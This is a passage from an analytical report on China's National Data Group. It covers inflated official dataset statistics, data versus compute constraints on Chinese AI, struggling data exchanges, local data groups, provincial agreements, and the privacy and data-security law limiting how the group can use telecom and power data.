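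Data labelling has its own government programme. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2024) set a goal for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year up to 2027. Seven cities host the pilot bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By June 2026 the bases had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data and employed 140,000 people to do it, according to *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (Wu and Liu, 2026). The total six months earlier was 85 petabytes, and Gao adds that the labelled data had by then helped developers build 260 models, which is one of the few official figures on how the data is used.

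### What the official counts measure

The figures have grown very quickly. The latest, for August 2026, come from a Xinhua report carried by GDN Online (2026), a Bahraini news site.

| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 petabytes | 11 terabytes |
| December 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 petabytes | 9 terabytes |
| March 2026 | over 116,000 | over 960 petabytes | 8 terabytes |
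| June 2026 | over 120,000 | over 1,565 petabytes | 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

The number of datasets almost tripled in the second half of 2025. Chinese organisations are unlikely to have collected, cleaned and labelled 65,000 new ones in six months. After ministries started asking, many organisations probably reported files they already had.

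Between March and June 2026, the volume of data rose by more than 60 percent while the number of datasets rose by about 3 percent. If the roughly 4,000 new datasets account for all the growth, they average about 150 terabytes each. A few huge video or scientific collections could explain this. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had gathered more than 320 petabytes of scientific data by the end of 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily, so the national total could jump if one institution reclassified part of its archive.

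The projects that the administration follows most closely account for less than a tenth of the June total volume. Yu Ying, a deputy head of the administration, said in July 2026 that the pilot organisations had built more than 106 petabytes and the chain leaders more than 45, National Business Daily reported.

Measuring data in petabytes also gives video more weight than text, because an hour of high-definition film takes up about as much space as a million pages of plain text. At four bytes a token, all the text that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would fill about 144 terabytes. The official total is more than 12,000 times as large, but that does not mean China has enough good text to train 12,000 such models.

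The counts don't measure access either. A national dataset platform opened in April 2026. By the end of June it listed 1,433 datasets and had 578 registered suppliers and buyers. In August it listed more than 1,700 datasets, according to JRJ, a little over 1 percent of the datasets officials count. The platform is a shared catalogue, and the files stay with their holders. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, expects the platform to bring together government agencies' data for AI training, and warns that the datasets will also serve the police and the social credit system.

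The evidence is thinnest on data quality. The official method checks the data and then trains a benchmark model on it, as the definition requires. National Business Daily reports that by July the testers had done this for 12 datasets, or one in ten thousand, with 45.63 million records in all. Many builders have probably run their own tests, but the national totals include every dataset, whether or not it helped a model.

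Sales figures are even less complete. In August 2025 Liu Liehong, the head of the administration, said that sales of high-quality datasets had reached a total of nearly 4 billion yuan by that June. Science and Technology Daily reported that the value of trade in companies' data products rose by 39.8 percent in 2025, but this includes products other than training data, such as credit checks. Huanqiu, a state media site, cites estimates by Accenture and other firms that China's market for AI training data was worth 12.29 billion yuan in 2025. These estimates can't be combined with the official total, because they cover different sellers and periods.

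In its draft plan, the administration asks government departments, state companies and AI developers to budget for data purchases, so as to build a "market consensus" on paying. This suggests that paying for datasets is not yet normal.

### Is data what holds Chinese AI back?

Officials usually present the shortage of good data as general, but the answer depends on the kind of model.

The USCC staff write that leading developers of general language models have largely exhausted the web as a source of training data. They cite Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that within about a year, website owners had closed off more than 28 percent of the most important sources in one widely used collection.

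"Exhausted" slightly overstates the shortage, since Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock, and some of those were artificial. But developers use the best text first, so what remains is worse. Chinese developers also start with less text in their own language. Chinese makes up roughly 5 percent of Common Crawl, the largest free archive of web pages, while English makes up more than 40 percent. Much of the writing in Chinese is inside apps such as WeChat, where the archive's software can't read it.

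The language gap matters less than one might conclude from these numbers, because a model that learns chemistry in English can explain it in Chinese. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. But Chinese text is hard to replace for subjects such as local law, medicine as Chinese hospitals practise it, and regional speech.

The case is much stronger for industry, because developers can't download data such as turbine vibrations from the public web. *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025), from the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state institute, reports that people don't agree on what a high-quality industrial dataset is and that standards for grading one are incomplete. CSET's introduction to the draft plan describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Local governments have paid for centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai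 and Hubei where people teach robots to move, according to the USCC.

This shortage is partly due to companies' reluctance to share. Factories have a lot of data, but companies treat their records as a competitive advantage, as USCC staff note.

The best evidence against a general data shortage is how good Chinese models already are. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, while the best American one was about six months behind. Chinese developers reached this level before the National Data Group had supplied them with anything.

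The size of that gap depends on the test. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. General benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether a model can run a chemical plant, so a country can have excellent chatbots and still lack the data for good industrial models. Chinese developers may also have used training material from abroad that a state data company would not provide. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

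Computing power looks like a tighter limit at the top. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training. A common rule of thumb explains why more text would not have solved this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

DeepSeek's earlier V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the same model on twice as much text would take twice as many operations, so a developer short of chips would have to use a smaller model or train for longer.

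A model can learn more from better text with the same number of operations, so a chip shortage makes the quality of data more valuable and its quantity less so. The administration acknowledges this in its draft plan, which recommends filtering data to cut training costs, even though the most prominent official figures are still volumes in petabytes.

China is also adding a lot of computing power. Yu Ying put the national total for AI at 2.4 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Tao and Ma (2026), in *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*, report that Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has 190,000 petaflops and uses 75,000 of them for work from Beijing, including model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu. These totals don't show that the shortage of the best chips is over, because they combine old and new chips in many buildings, while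 a large training run needs thousands of similar chips on one fast network.

Synthetic data, which software generates, fills some of the gaps. Alibaba used its older models to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks and exercises. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, invented more than 20,000 software tools in 2025 to train its K2 model to use tools. According to estimates in Huanqiu, the Chinese market for synthetic data grew from 0.95 billion yuan in 2021 to 4.51 billion in 2025.

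Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the result, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It works less well for inspecting electrical transformers. A simulator can draw a thousand oil leaks in different weather, but only the kinds its programmers know about. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose rare cases, which are what an inspector wants to find. Mixing in real data largely prevents this, so synthetic data supplements a real dataset but doesn't replace it.

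On this evidence, chips probably limit China's best general models more than data does. Data is a much more plausible bottleneck for AI in factories, power systems, hospitals and robots. The group would do better to collect detailed records of a few thousand equipment failures than to add another large batch of web text. Two of its shareholders are grid companies, so it has a reasonable chance of getting those records.

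### What police video did for facial-recognition firms

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a study by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides some earlier evidence that government data can help Chinese AI companies. It examines facial recognition companies, which often receive surveillance video from the police forces that hire them. A company may then reuse the video, or software trained on it, in a product for shops or offices.

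The economists gathered records on more than 7,000 facial-recognition firms and almost 3 million government contracts. They measured innovation by the new software that firms registered with the government, and used a language model to classify the software as commercial or government products based on its descriptions. They couldn't see how much video a firm received, so they classified contracts as data-rich or data-scarce depending on whether the police had many cameras or few.

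The economists compared firms that won data-rich contracts with firms that won data-scarce ones, because both kinds of contract bring money, experience and a well-known customer. Comparing winners with firms that won no contract would have mixed those benefits with the effect of the data. As an illustration, if firms with data-scarce contracts went from 10 commercial products to 13, and firms with data-rich ones went from 10 to 16, the extra three would be the first estimate of the data's effect. They then added another comparison to remove differences between the places that awarded the contracts, which is why they call the method "triple differences".

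One study found that firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than firms with data-scarce ones. They also produced more software for storing and handling large amounts of data, which they would have needed if the contracts gave them more video.

The study's main weakness is that it uses cameras as a proxy for data. A city could have thousands of cameras and give a contractor very little footage. Police forces also choose their suppliers, and those with the most cameras may choose the most promising firms, although the economists checked whether the firms were already developing differently before their contracts. The number of registered products doesn't measure their quality or sales. Facial recognition is also an unusual industry because the state is a huge customer and holds the kind of data the firms need. The study did not try to measure the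 harm to the people filmed, which has to be weighed against the gain in commercial software.

The same economists and Andrew Kao took up that wider question in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local unrest led police to buy more facial recognition, and that the purchases made later protests less likely. Firms produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after a government contract than before it. This figure includes the effects of the contract's revenue and of having the government as a customer, so it is weaker evidence about data than the earlier comparison.

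More recent material covers more industries but includes less testing. The administration has published 417 model cases of data use, and the USCC describes one in Wuhan, where public traffic data helped companies plan medicine deliveries. Officials pick these cases because they succeeded, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that lacked the data.

Companies would get data from the National Data Group on very different terms from those the police offered facial-recognition firms. The police paid those firms, whereas a developer will have to pay the group. The firms also received the police video for a specific job, so the data suited the product from the start, and they could ask an officer what a strange image showed. A developer who buys a finished dataset gets data that someone else thought would be useful.

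A firm with police video also had something its rivals lacked, which gave it a good reason to build products quickly. If the group sells the same dataset to everyone, the whole industry may improve without any one firm gaining an advantage. That could be better for the country, but the 2023 result can't be used to estimate how large the benefit would be. A closer match to the police-video case would be a small AI firm that wins a contract to inspect State Grid's transformers and trains its model on the photographs, though State Grid can sign that contract without the National Data Group.

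## Data exchanges and local data companies

Before it created the National Data Group, China tried to build a data market through its local governments. They opened exchanges where companies could list data for sale, then set up their own companies to process and sell it. The exchanges attracted much less trade than their founders expected. The local companies are better established, largely because they have business besides selling data. The National Data Group now has to find a role alongside them.

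### The record of the exchanges

Exchanges handle products such as datasets, reports and query services. In Jiangsu, for example, the exchange registers and lists each product, checks that it complies with the law and helps the seller find buyers.

The first exchange opened in 2015 in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province. A manager there predicted 10 billion yuan of trade, Stokols recounts, but by 2019 the exchange handled only about 5 million yuan a year. A corruption crackdown later caught many Guiyang officials, and the head of the city's data bureau was accused of using state data centres to mine cryptocurrency. The exchange is still open, and by May 2026 it had listed 85 products that companies had made from Guizhou's licensed public data, according to 新京报.

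Beijing and Shanghai opened exchanges in 2021, and Shenzhen and Guangzhou followed in 2022. Shanghai's turnover was 1.16 billion yuan in 2023, the most recent annual figure Stokols gives. This is more than 200 times Guiyang's turnover in 2019, but only about an eighth of what its manager had predicted. Shanghai has listed about 2,700 datasets and worked with auditors on detailed guidelines for valuing data. Stokols nevertheless calls the volume of data on the exchanges "paltry".

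The Beijing exchange had between 0 and 5 percent of the national market for data trading platforms in 2024, according to a merger notice on the website of Beijing's market regulator.

Newer platforms can list many products but get little use. In June 2026 a platform in Wuhan became the first to price AI data by the token, according to a Futures Daily review of the data market. It had 914 participating organisations and 1,496 products. Customers had called up data more than 150,000 times since it opened, or about 100 times per product, although some calls may be worth much more than others.

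### Why turnover is a poor measure

An exchange's turnover can include deals it did little to arrange. Suppose a bank and a telecom operator privately agree on a three-year data contract worth 9 million yuan and then register it with an exchange. The exchange could report 9 million yuan of trade that year, even though it neither introduced the parties nor set the price, and the bank has paid only 3 million yuan so far.

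Resales can inflate the total too. If a local data company sells a dataset to a software firm for 2 million yuan, and the firm sells an improved version to a bank for 5 million, the two sales add up to 7 million, although the bank, the only final user, paid 5 million. Two exchanges that count differently could therefore report very different figures for the same sales.

The value of trade in companies' data products rose by 39.8 percent in 2025, and the number of products grew by 29.29 percent, according to 央视新闻's *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%* (2026). The trade figure includes sales made outside the exchanges, so it can't show whether the exchanges have recovered. If both figures cover the same products, the average value of trade per product rose by about 8 percent, but officials gave no total in yuan.

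China's data industry was worth 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, a much larger figure that often appears in coverage of the market. It includes businesses such as storage, computing and security as well as data sales. Shanghai's turnover for 2023 would be less than 0.02 percent of it.

Turnover figures can also leave out useful exchanges of data. A parts maker might give a carmaker access to its machine records in return for a larger order, with no separate price for the data. In July 2026 the National Data Administration encouraged companies to swap data for other data, orders, services or AI models, 新京报 reported. Chen Hongmin, an industry researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote in Yicai in October 2026 that more than 60 percent of the projects in a recent national data competition used such arrangements. Competition entries are not a representative sample, however, and Chen notes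 that leading private companies took little part.

### Why so little data changed hands

Data is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. It is most severe for a single fact, such as the location of a mineral deposit. A large dataset is easier to sell because a buyer can inspect a sample without getting the rest. However, the seller can pick a sample that is better than the rest of the data.

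Good data can also disappear from the market when buyers can't judge its quality. Suppose an AI developer finds two collections of factory accident reports on an exchange. One would be worth 1 million yuan to the developer and the other nothing, but they look the same in the catalogue. The developer should offer no more than the average, 500,000 yuan, for either. If the good collection cost 700,000 yuan to prepare, its owner will refuse, and only the worthless one will be left. George Akerlof explained this in 1970 with the example of used cars.

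An exchange can help by testing products before listing them or by holding the payment until the buyer has tried the data. But testing is expensive, and a dataset that improves one model may do nothing for another. The exchanges' compliance checks assess whether the seller has the right to offer the data, not whether the data is useful.

Companies can also trade data without an exchange. An executive at a Shanghai data analytics firm told Stokols that two companies can simply sign a contract, and that exchanges mostly handle government data. The executive compared exchanges to the stock market, except that nobody has to use them. Companies stay away partly because data is harder to trade than shares. Strangers can trade shares in seconds because one share in a company is the same as the next, but a buyer of turbine data has to discuss formats, updates and permitted uses with the seller. Once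 they are talking directly, they have little need for an exchange.

Listing also has risks. Competitors can learn from a dataset's description which customers a company serves or what its machines can do. Officials also learn what data the company holds, and they may ask how the company got it. State-owned banks and telecom operators have listed some data, according to Stokols, but they are more used to official scrutiny and may have political reasons to take part.

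Chen argues that real trade is slow to arrive if officials build marketplaces too early. He writes that factors of production such as labour and technology went through three stages: their owners used them, then shared them with people they knew, and finally traded them in open markets. In his view, Chinese data is still mostly at the first stage, though sharing is growing quickly. His example of the first stage is Huatai, a paper company that cut its purchasing costs by 12 percent by making better use of its own data.

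Chen's account fits the Guiyang exchange well. But it doesn't specify how long each stage should last, so people could use it to excuse almost any amount of failure. It also doesn't settle whether open trading is the right final stage for data. Companies may still prefer private contracts in a mature market, because they suit a product that needs so much explanation.

### No more new exchanges

In February 2026, the National Data Administration and three other agencies decided that local governments should, in principle, stop opening data exchanges. According to Futures Daily, their policy calls for strictly controlling the number of exchanges and merging them where suitable. Under the policy, exchanges are to focus on compliance and price discovery, platform companies on services for particular industries, and data firms on making products.

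Finding market prices will be the hardest of these tasks because it takes many sales of similar products. The exchanges have had few sales, and the products sold have varied widely.

Compliance services may be a more realistic business. 第一财经's *上海数据交易所已核发首批15份数据产权登记凭证* (2026) reports that the Shanghai exchange had issued its first 15 certificates of data property rights by the end of October 2026, covering fields such as shipping, finance, farming and AI. A company could find such a certificate useful even if it then sold the data privately.

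### The local data groups

The local data groups are companies owned by provinces or cities, and they usually hold the licence to operate their government's public data. At least 27 provinces and autonomous regions had a provincial group by mid-2025, according to Stokols. Zhejiang and Shandong launched theirs in August 2026, so the number is probably higher now, unless the 27 already included earlier companies in those two provinces. Many cities also have their own groups, including Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Wuhan.

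These companies have very different origins:

| Company | Launched | Origins and main work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Data Group | 2022 | Operates data from the city government and its state-owned companies |
| Jiangsu Data Group | Planned in 2024 | Combines assets of provincial companies; handles public data, the provincial exchange and digital government |
| Shandong Data Group | August 2026 | Led by Inspur, a local IT company |
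| Zhejiang Data Group | August 2026 | Owned by Hangzhou Iron and Steel; focuses on AI companies |
| Ningbo Data Group | October 2026 | Owned by the city; handles data, infrastructure, applications and investment |

The general manager of Qingdao's data company compares its work to that of a "primary developer" of land, which clears a site and installs roads and pipes before others build on it. A data company prepares government files that other firms turn into products.

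The government caps the fees for this work, but the groups also earn money by building and maintaining government computer systems, renting out computing power and investing in other companies. Ningbo's city news site lists smart-city systems, port information services and software testing among the businesses of the city's new group. In June 2026 Guizhou's data group agreed with the local branch of China Telecom to sell computing services together and build datasets for industry, according to Guizhou's provincial broadcaster.

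This mixture makes the groups more stable than the exchanges, since a government needs its computer systems maintained even if nobody buys its data. It also makes them hard to assess. A data group could report rising revenue for years because its province keeps awarding it IT contracts.

The groups also have to decide how much to leave to other firms. Guangzhou separates the company that runs its public data platform from the firms that make and sell products (运商分离). The city's data group has operated the platform since August 2024. The separation is meant to make the market fairer, because a company that supplies data to its own competitors could favour itself. Outside firms also make the products in Jiangsu, but the separation there is less complete because the government assigned both the data licence and the exchange to the same group.

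### Beijing Data Group

Beijing's city government formed its data group by combining companies it already owned. The group opened on 11 September 2025 with 3 billion yuan of registered capital, all from the Beijing State-Owned Assets Management Corporation, according to China Daily's *Beijing takes major step in data infrastructure, digital economic development* (2025). The group's tasks include digital systems for government offices, hospitals, transport and schools.

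The group did not start from nothing. 新京报 reports that it was built around existing businesses, including Capital Information, which provides IT services, and a company that issues digital certificates. The merger notice lists four more companies that the group was to receive without payment:

| Company | Stake | Previous owner | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing International Big Data Exchange | 100% | Beijing Financial Holdings Group | Data trading |
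| Beijing Financial Big Data | 100% | Beijing Financial Holdings Group | Credit information, use of public data, digital government |
| Yizhuang Smart City Research Institute | 100% | Yizhuang Investment Holdings | Smart-city systems, computing |
| Northern Computing Network | 72.5% | Beijing Electronics Holding | Computing |

The transfers could be free because Beijing's authorities were on both sides. Private investors would have wanted to be paid for the exchange, and the track record of data exchanges would have made it hard to agree on a price.

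Only one of the four companies is an exchange. The others sell computing, credit information and IT systems, which already had customers. Belonging to the group gives the exchange a better chance of surviving, because other parts of the group can fund it and send it business. It also makes the exchange's results harder to interpret, since trade between sister companies could raise its turnover even if the exchange attracted no new customers.

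The group may also have a conflict of interest, because one of its companies develops products from public data and another runs the exchange where competitors might list theirs. Beijing could reduce the problem by publishing the exchange's fees and listing rules and applying them equally to everyone.

Beijing has combined its data businesses, but they are small nationally. The merger notice puts each company's 2024 share at 5 percent or less in every market it lists.

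### The logistics company and the "gap"

China Digital Connection Logistics Information, the central government's earlier data company, pools logistics data and opened in Shanghai on 19 December 2024. *China Sets Up First Central SOE for Data Science in Shanghai* (Liao, 2024) describes it as the first central state-owned enterprise for data science and technology.

According to China Daily's *Shanghai's first data tech State-owned enterprise launched* (2024), the company plans a national platform for logistics data, which should reduce the cost of moving goods. A container may travel by ship, train and truck, and each carrier keeps its own records. If the port can see on the platform that a train is two hours late, it can load another train first.

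This company already existed, so Xinhua's claim that the National Data Group filled a gap is true only in the sense that China had no central company covering every industry.

The national logistics company set a precedent by including a local data company, Shanghai Data Group, among its six investors. The others are another Shanghai company and four central companies, including China Merchants, which runs ports, and TravelSky, which runs airline booking systems. Shanghai Data Group's share gives it a reason to want the logistics company to succeed. The National Data Group has no local data company among its owners.

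The work of the two central companies could also overlap. National Data Group's remit is broad enough to include transport, so an AI developer looking for data on truck movements might approach either company. To avoid duplication, the logistics company could prepare freight data and National Data Group could combine it with data from other industries, but they have not announced such an arrangement.

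### Partner, wholesaler or consolidator

Science and Technology Daily reported at the launch that the National Data Group and local governments would share capabilities and experience and expand business together. This official wording is friendly but vague, and could describe at least three quite different companies.

As a partner, the group would work with local companies on particular projects. It might provide software or customers while a provincial company provided data and local knowledge. Other companies already have such partnerships. For example, Zhejiang's data group and the local branch of China Telecom have run a platform together since September 2026, where customers can use several large AI models and pay for computing.

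As a wholesaler, the group would buy cleaned data from many provinces, combine it and sell it nationally. A bank that lends across China could then sign one contract instead of dealing with each province. AI developers would also benefit, because a model trained on hospital records from one province may work badly in another.

As a consolidator, it would take over local companies or their business, as Beijing's group did within one city.

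Wang Chunhui, the Nanjing professor, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the group should concentrate on shared infrastructure, basic data and technology that everyone needs. Local companies would develop data particular to their region, and private firms would build applications. He expects the group to take three to five years to lead work on connecting and standardising data from telecoms, energy, government and other important industries.

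This division would avoid much duplicated work, but the boundary between the first two layers is unclear. Shanghai's company registrations, for example, are local data to the city but basic data to a national credit agency. Local groups have also built much of the infrastructure that Wang would give to the national company. Beijing's group has computing businesses, and Jiangsu's runs a secure development centre. The local groups would have to stop expanding in fields where they already have staff and customers.

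Stokols sees the group's creation as an attempt to consolidate a fragmented system of exchanges and local companies that some people consider ineffective. The February policy on merging exchanges supports this view, as do officials' complaints about scattered data. But consolidation can mean introducing common rules and a common sales channel without changing who owns the local companies.

A full takeover would be difficult. The city of Beijing moved its companies from one city owner to another, but SASAC doesn't own the provincial groups. Provinces would have to give their companies away, sell them, or hand them over on the central government's orders. Buying them could be expensive. The groups of Beijing, Shanghai, Fujian and Ningbo alone have 19.5 billion yuan of registered capital, almost two-thirds as much as the National Data Group. Registered capital is not a purchase price, but it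 gives a rough idea of the scale.

Provinces also have financial reasons to keep control. Local governments' income from selling land-use rights fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, and many hope to earn money from data. These hopes are probably too high, since even Shanghai's exchange turned over only 1.16 billion yuan in 2023, and most of that would have gone to the sellers. But a province may still guard a small income that it expects to grow. If the National Data Group held the licence for a province's data, the profit would go to the group's owners, and Hebei, where Xiong'an is located, is the only province with even an indirect stake.

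Whether provinces would accept a wholesaler depends partly on the cap on a licensed operator's revenue. If an operator is already at the cap, extra customers from the National Data Group would push its prices down instead of raising its income. It is probably more common for an operator to have few customers, in which case it could earn more before reaching the cap. Datasets for training AI may be the easiest product to start with, because at least one province, Hunan, leaves their prices to negotiation.

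Telecom operators complicate all three arrangements. China Telecom, for example, is a shareholder in the National Data Group and also works with the data groups in Guizhou and Zhejiang. It could introduce the national and provincial groups to each other, but it might also prefer to keep the local business for itself.

Two Shanghai commentators, a law professor and the head of a trade association, are more optimistic. In interviews excerpted in China Daily's *New group will help boost unified data market* (2026), they expect the group to give more companies access to valuable data and the industry to become more specialised. This is plausible if the group buys from local companies and sells to everyone on the same terms, but less so if local companies see it as a rival and withhold their best data.

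The National Data Administration could settle some of these questions. It said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up work on the main policy document for a single national data market, Yicai reported. The document is supposed to help everyone who supplies, processes or develops data earn a reasonable income. To do that, it would have to address what a province receives when a national company sells the province's data.

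### The agreements with Hebei and Ningxia

The group signed its first agreement with a province on 18 November 2026, in Hebei's capital, Shijiazhuang. Two days later it signed a second with Ningxia, a small region in the northwest, at the group's headquarters in Xiong'an. 新京报's *3天内，新央企与2个省级政府签约* (2026) describes both ceremonies. Chen Ronghui, the general manager, signed both agreements for the group, and a senior provincial official signed each for the other side.

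The Hebei agreement covers the use of data, including licensed public data, as well as AI applications, data infrastructure and joint research, according to Yicai. Hebei hopes the group's headquarters will attract other data companies. The two sides also want to develop products in Xiong'an for use across the province and then the whole country.

The group will work with Ningxia on data development, links between computing centres, the AI industry and data security. Ningxia is one of the western hubs of the national computing network and has roughly 7 million people, so it has more to offer in computing than in data about its residents. The group's chairman, Jian Qin, said Ningxia would be a priority in its work in the west.

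The Ningxia projects will start one at a time, as each is ready (成熟一项、启动一项). This is sensible for a new company with few staff and reduces the pressure to announce projects that won't work, but it also means neither side has to start anything by a particular date. No such rule has been reported for Hebei.

The published accounts of the two agreements mention no sum of money, no deadline and no dataset that either government will hand over. Chinese governments and state companies sign many framework agreements like these, and some lead to large projects, others to very little. The first concrete sign of progress would be a licence, a contract with a price or a product on sale.

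State television called the two agreements the first round of "central-local cooperation pilots", according to Yicai. The report appeared on 20 November, the day of the signing with Ningxia, so the pilots were still only planned.

Hebei and Ningxia were also relatively easy places to start, since Hebei wants Xiong'an to succeed and Ningxia wants customers for its computing centres. Neither is known for a powerful data company or a leading exchange. An agreement with Shanghai, Guangdong or Guizhou would be better evidence that the group can work with companies that might lose business to it. News reports up to 6 December mention no agreement with a third province.

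### Recruitment and a false takeover

The group began its first outside recruitment in early November 2026. It was looking for experienced staff and new graduates, according to a report on the news site China.com. The jobs included AI algorithm engineers, data security researchers, data product planners, and staff to work in marketing and deliver projects to customers. Graduates had until 30 November to apply.

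These jobs would begin to fill the gap in AI experience among the group's leaders. They also suggest that the group wants to build and sell products itself, not just coordinate other companies. The graduate recruitment is mainly for people finishing their degrees in 2027, so many recruits will not be available for months.

Fraudsters circulated notices that data businesses were to be handed over to the group. They also used its name on apps and websites, some of which promised gifts to people who signed in every day. On 6 December the group said that the notices and their official seals were forged and that it had reported the matter to the authorities, according to Yicai. The notices were fairly believable, since the government has yet to explain publicly which work belongs to the national company and which to the local ones.

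## Privacy and security limits on the data

Phone networks and electricity meters are two of the National Data Group's most obvious potential sources, and both record details of people's daily lives. Chinese law usually lets companies sell such records only with the customer's permission or after making it impossible to tell whose they are.

There is no public record of any telecom or power shareholder giving customer data to the group. China Daily's launch report names the shareholders, and Stokols treats their stakes as a clue to the group's position in "data-rich" industries, but neither mentions a transfer. The following example is therefore invented.

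### A credit check from phones and meters

Suppose the group wants to help banks lend to small shops. A shopkeeper may claim to be open six days a week when the shop has been shut for months. China Mobile's records show where the shopkeeper's phone is during the day, and State Grid's records show whether the shop uses electricity. The group could combine these records into a score for how likely the shop is to be trading.

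The main privacy statute is the *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. It covers information about any identifiable person. That clearly includes phone locations, and the law classes a person's whereabouts as sensitive, along with health and financial account details. It probably also includes meter readings from a home or a one-person business, but generally not those from a large factory.

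A company needs a legal ground to use personal information, such as consent, performing a contract with the person, carrying out a legal duty, responding to an emergency, or making reasonable use of information that is already public. China Mobile has to know where a phone is to connect a call, so its contract with the customer covers that use. It doesn't need to share the phone's location with a bank to connect the call, so it would have to ask the customer before doing so.

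China Mobile would need the shopkeeper's "separate consent", a specific yes to this one use, and would have to name the recipient and explain the purpose and the kinds of data involved. State Grid would have to do the same for the meter readings, and so would the group before it sent the score to the bank. If the bank later wanted to use the score to sell insurance, it would have to ask again. Neither China Mobile nor State Grid could cut off a customer who refused.

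One screen in a loan application could collect all these permissions. Permission to train the model behind the score is much harder to get, because the model needs records from shops that failed, and their owners have little reason to reply. If the group asked 10 million customers and 3 percent agreed, it would have 300,000 records from an unrepresentative set of people. Financial regulators may rule out even that, because their planned AI guidelines for banks and insurers would prohibit using personal information as training data (Li, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

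The group could instead work as a contractor. The privacy law does not require separate consent when a company hands data to a contractor that only follows its instructions, but the contractor can't use the data for its own products. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds a restriction for firms that serve government bodies or operators of critical infrastructure, which would normally include telecom and power networks. Such firms may not keep their clients' data or link it with other data unless the clients agree. China Mobile and State Grid could agree to this, but their agreement would not replace their customers' consent.

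State bodies such as ministries can process personal information without consent if they need it for their legal duties, although they normally have to tell people they are doing so. The same applies to organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs. State ownership alone would not let the group use this exception to sell scores to banks, because that is ordinary business.

The law is less clear about licensed government data. A tax office collects a shopkeeper's records to assess taxes, and using them to help a bank is a different purpose. The privacy law does not mention authorised operation. It lets only laws and administrative regulations add further exceptions to the consent requirement, and the trial licensing rules rank below both. On a plain reading, a licence lets the group work with government data, but the group still needs consent for personal records.

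A certificate of data rights would not solve the problem either, because the trial registration guidelines require the registrar to check that the applicant obtained any personal information lawfully.

### Ordinary, important and core data

Chinese security law sorts data by the harm its misuse could cause. The main statute is the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated into English by Stanford University's DigiChina project. "Important data" could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or altered. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. Chinese officials usually call everything else "general data."

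| Kind of data | Possible example | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One shop's monthly electricity use | Basic security, and consent if it is personal |
| Personal information on more than 10 million people | Phone locations for a large city | A senior manager in charge of security who can report directly to the regulator; regular drills and risk monitoring |
| Important | Detailed loads across a province's power grid | The same, plus a risk assessment before sharing and another every year |
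| Core | Power supply to key military sites | Stricter state rules, with fines of up to 10 million yuan |

Combining data can raise its grade. One shop's meter reading is harmless, but hourly readings from every substation in a province could show a saboteur which one to attack. This complicates the work of a company whose business is to combine data. China Mobile has about a billion customers, so records on just 1 percent of them would reach the 10-million level.

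Finance now has more exact thresholds for important data. In June 2026 six agencies published a guide to classifying data in financial information services. *从原则到细则* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, reports that the guide sets fairly clear numbers for when a collection of personal information may count as important data. If the guide applied to the shop score, the product could face stricter rules just because it had gained customers.

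For serious breaches of the privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data and privacy laws. The National Data Group has no previous year's turnover, and 50 million yuan is less than 0.2 percent of its registered capital. Regulators can also suspend its business, which would be a greater threat to it than a fine.

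### New rules in 2026

Since 20 August 2026, holders of important data have had detailed rules for their yearly risk assessment. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026), they must file a report within 20 working days of finishing the assessment. It should cover the risks from combining data and from AI, including models that memorise personal information and later reveal it.

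Companies can carry out the assessment themselves. The draft rules would have obliged regulators to require an outside assessor in some cases, but the final rules only allow them to. A company whose business is combining data has a conflict of interest in judging how dangerous the combination is. The group would be more credible if it hired an outside assessor every year and published a summary.

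In August, the internet regulator proposed stricter draft rules for certain companies that hold personal information on at least 10 million people. Each company would need an oversight committee of at least seven members, at least two-thirds of them outsiders. Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026) expected the regulator to finalise the rules soon. They would not automatically cover the National Data Group, because the regulator designates each company after an application, which it can demand. If the group were designated, its ability to meet the outsider requirement would depend largely on whether a telecom executive could count as an outsider.

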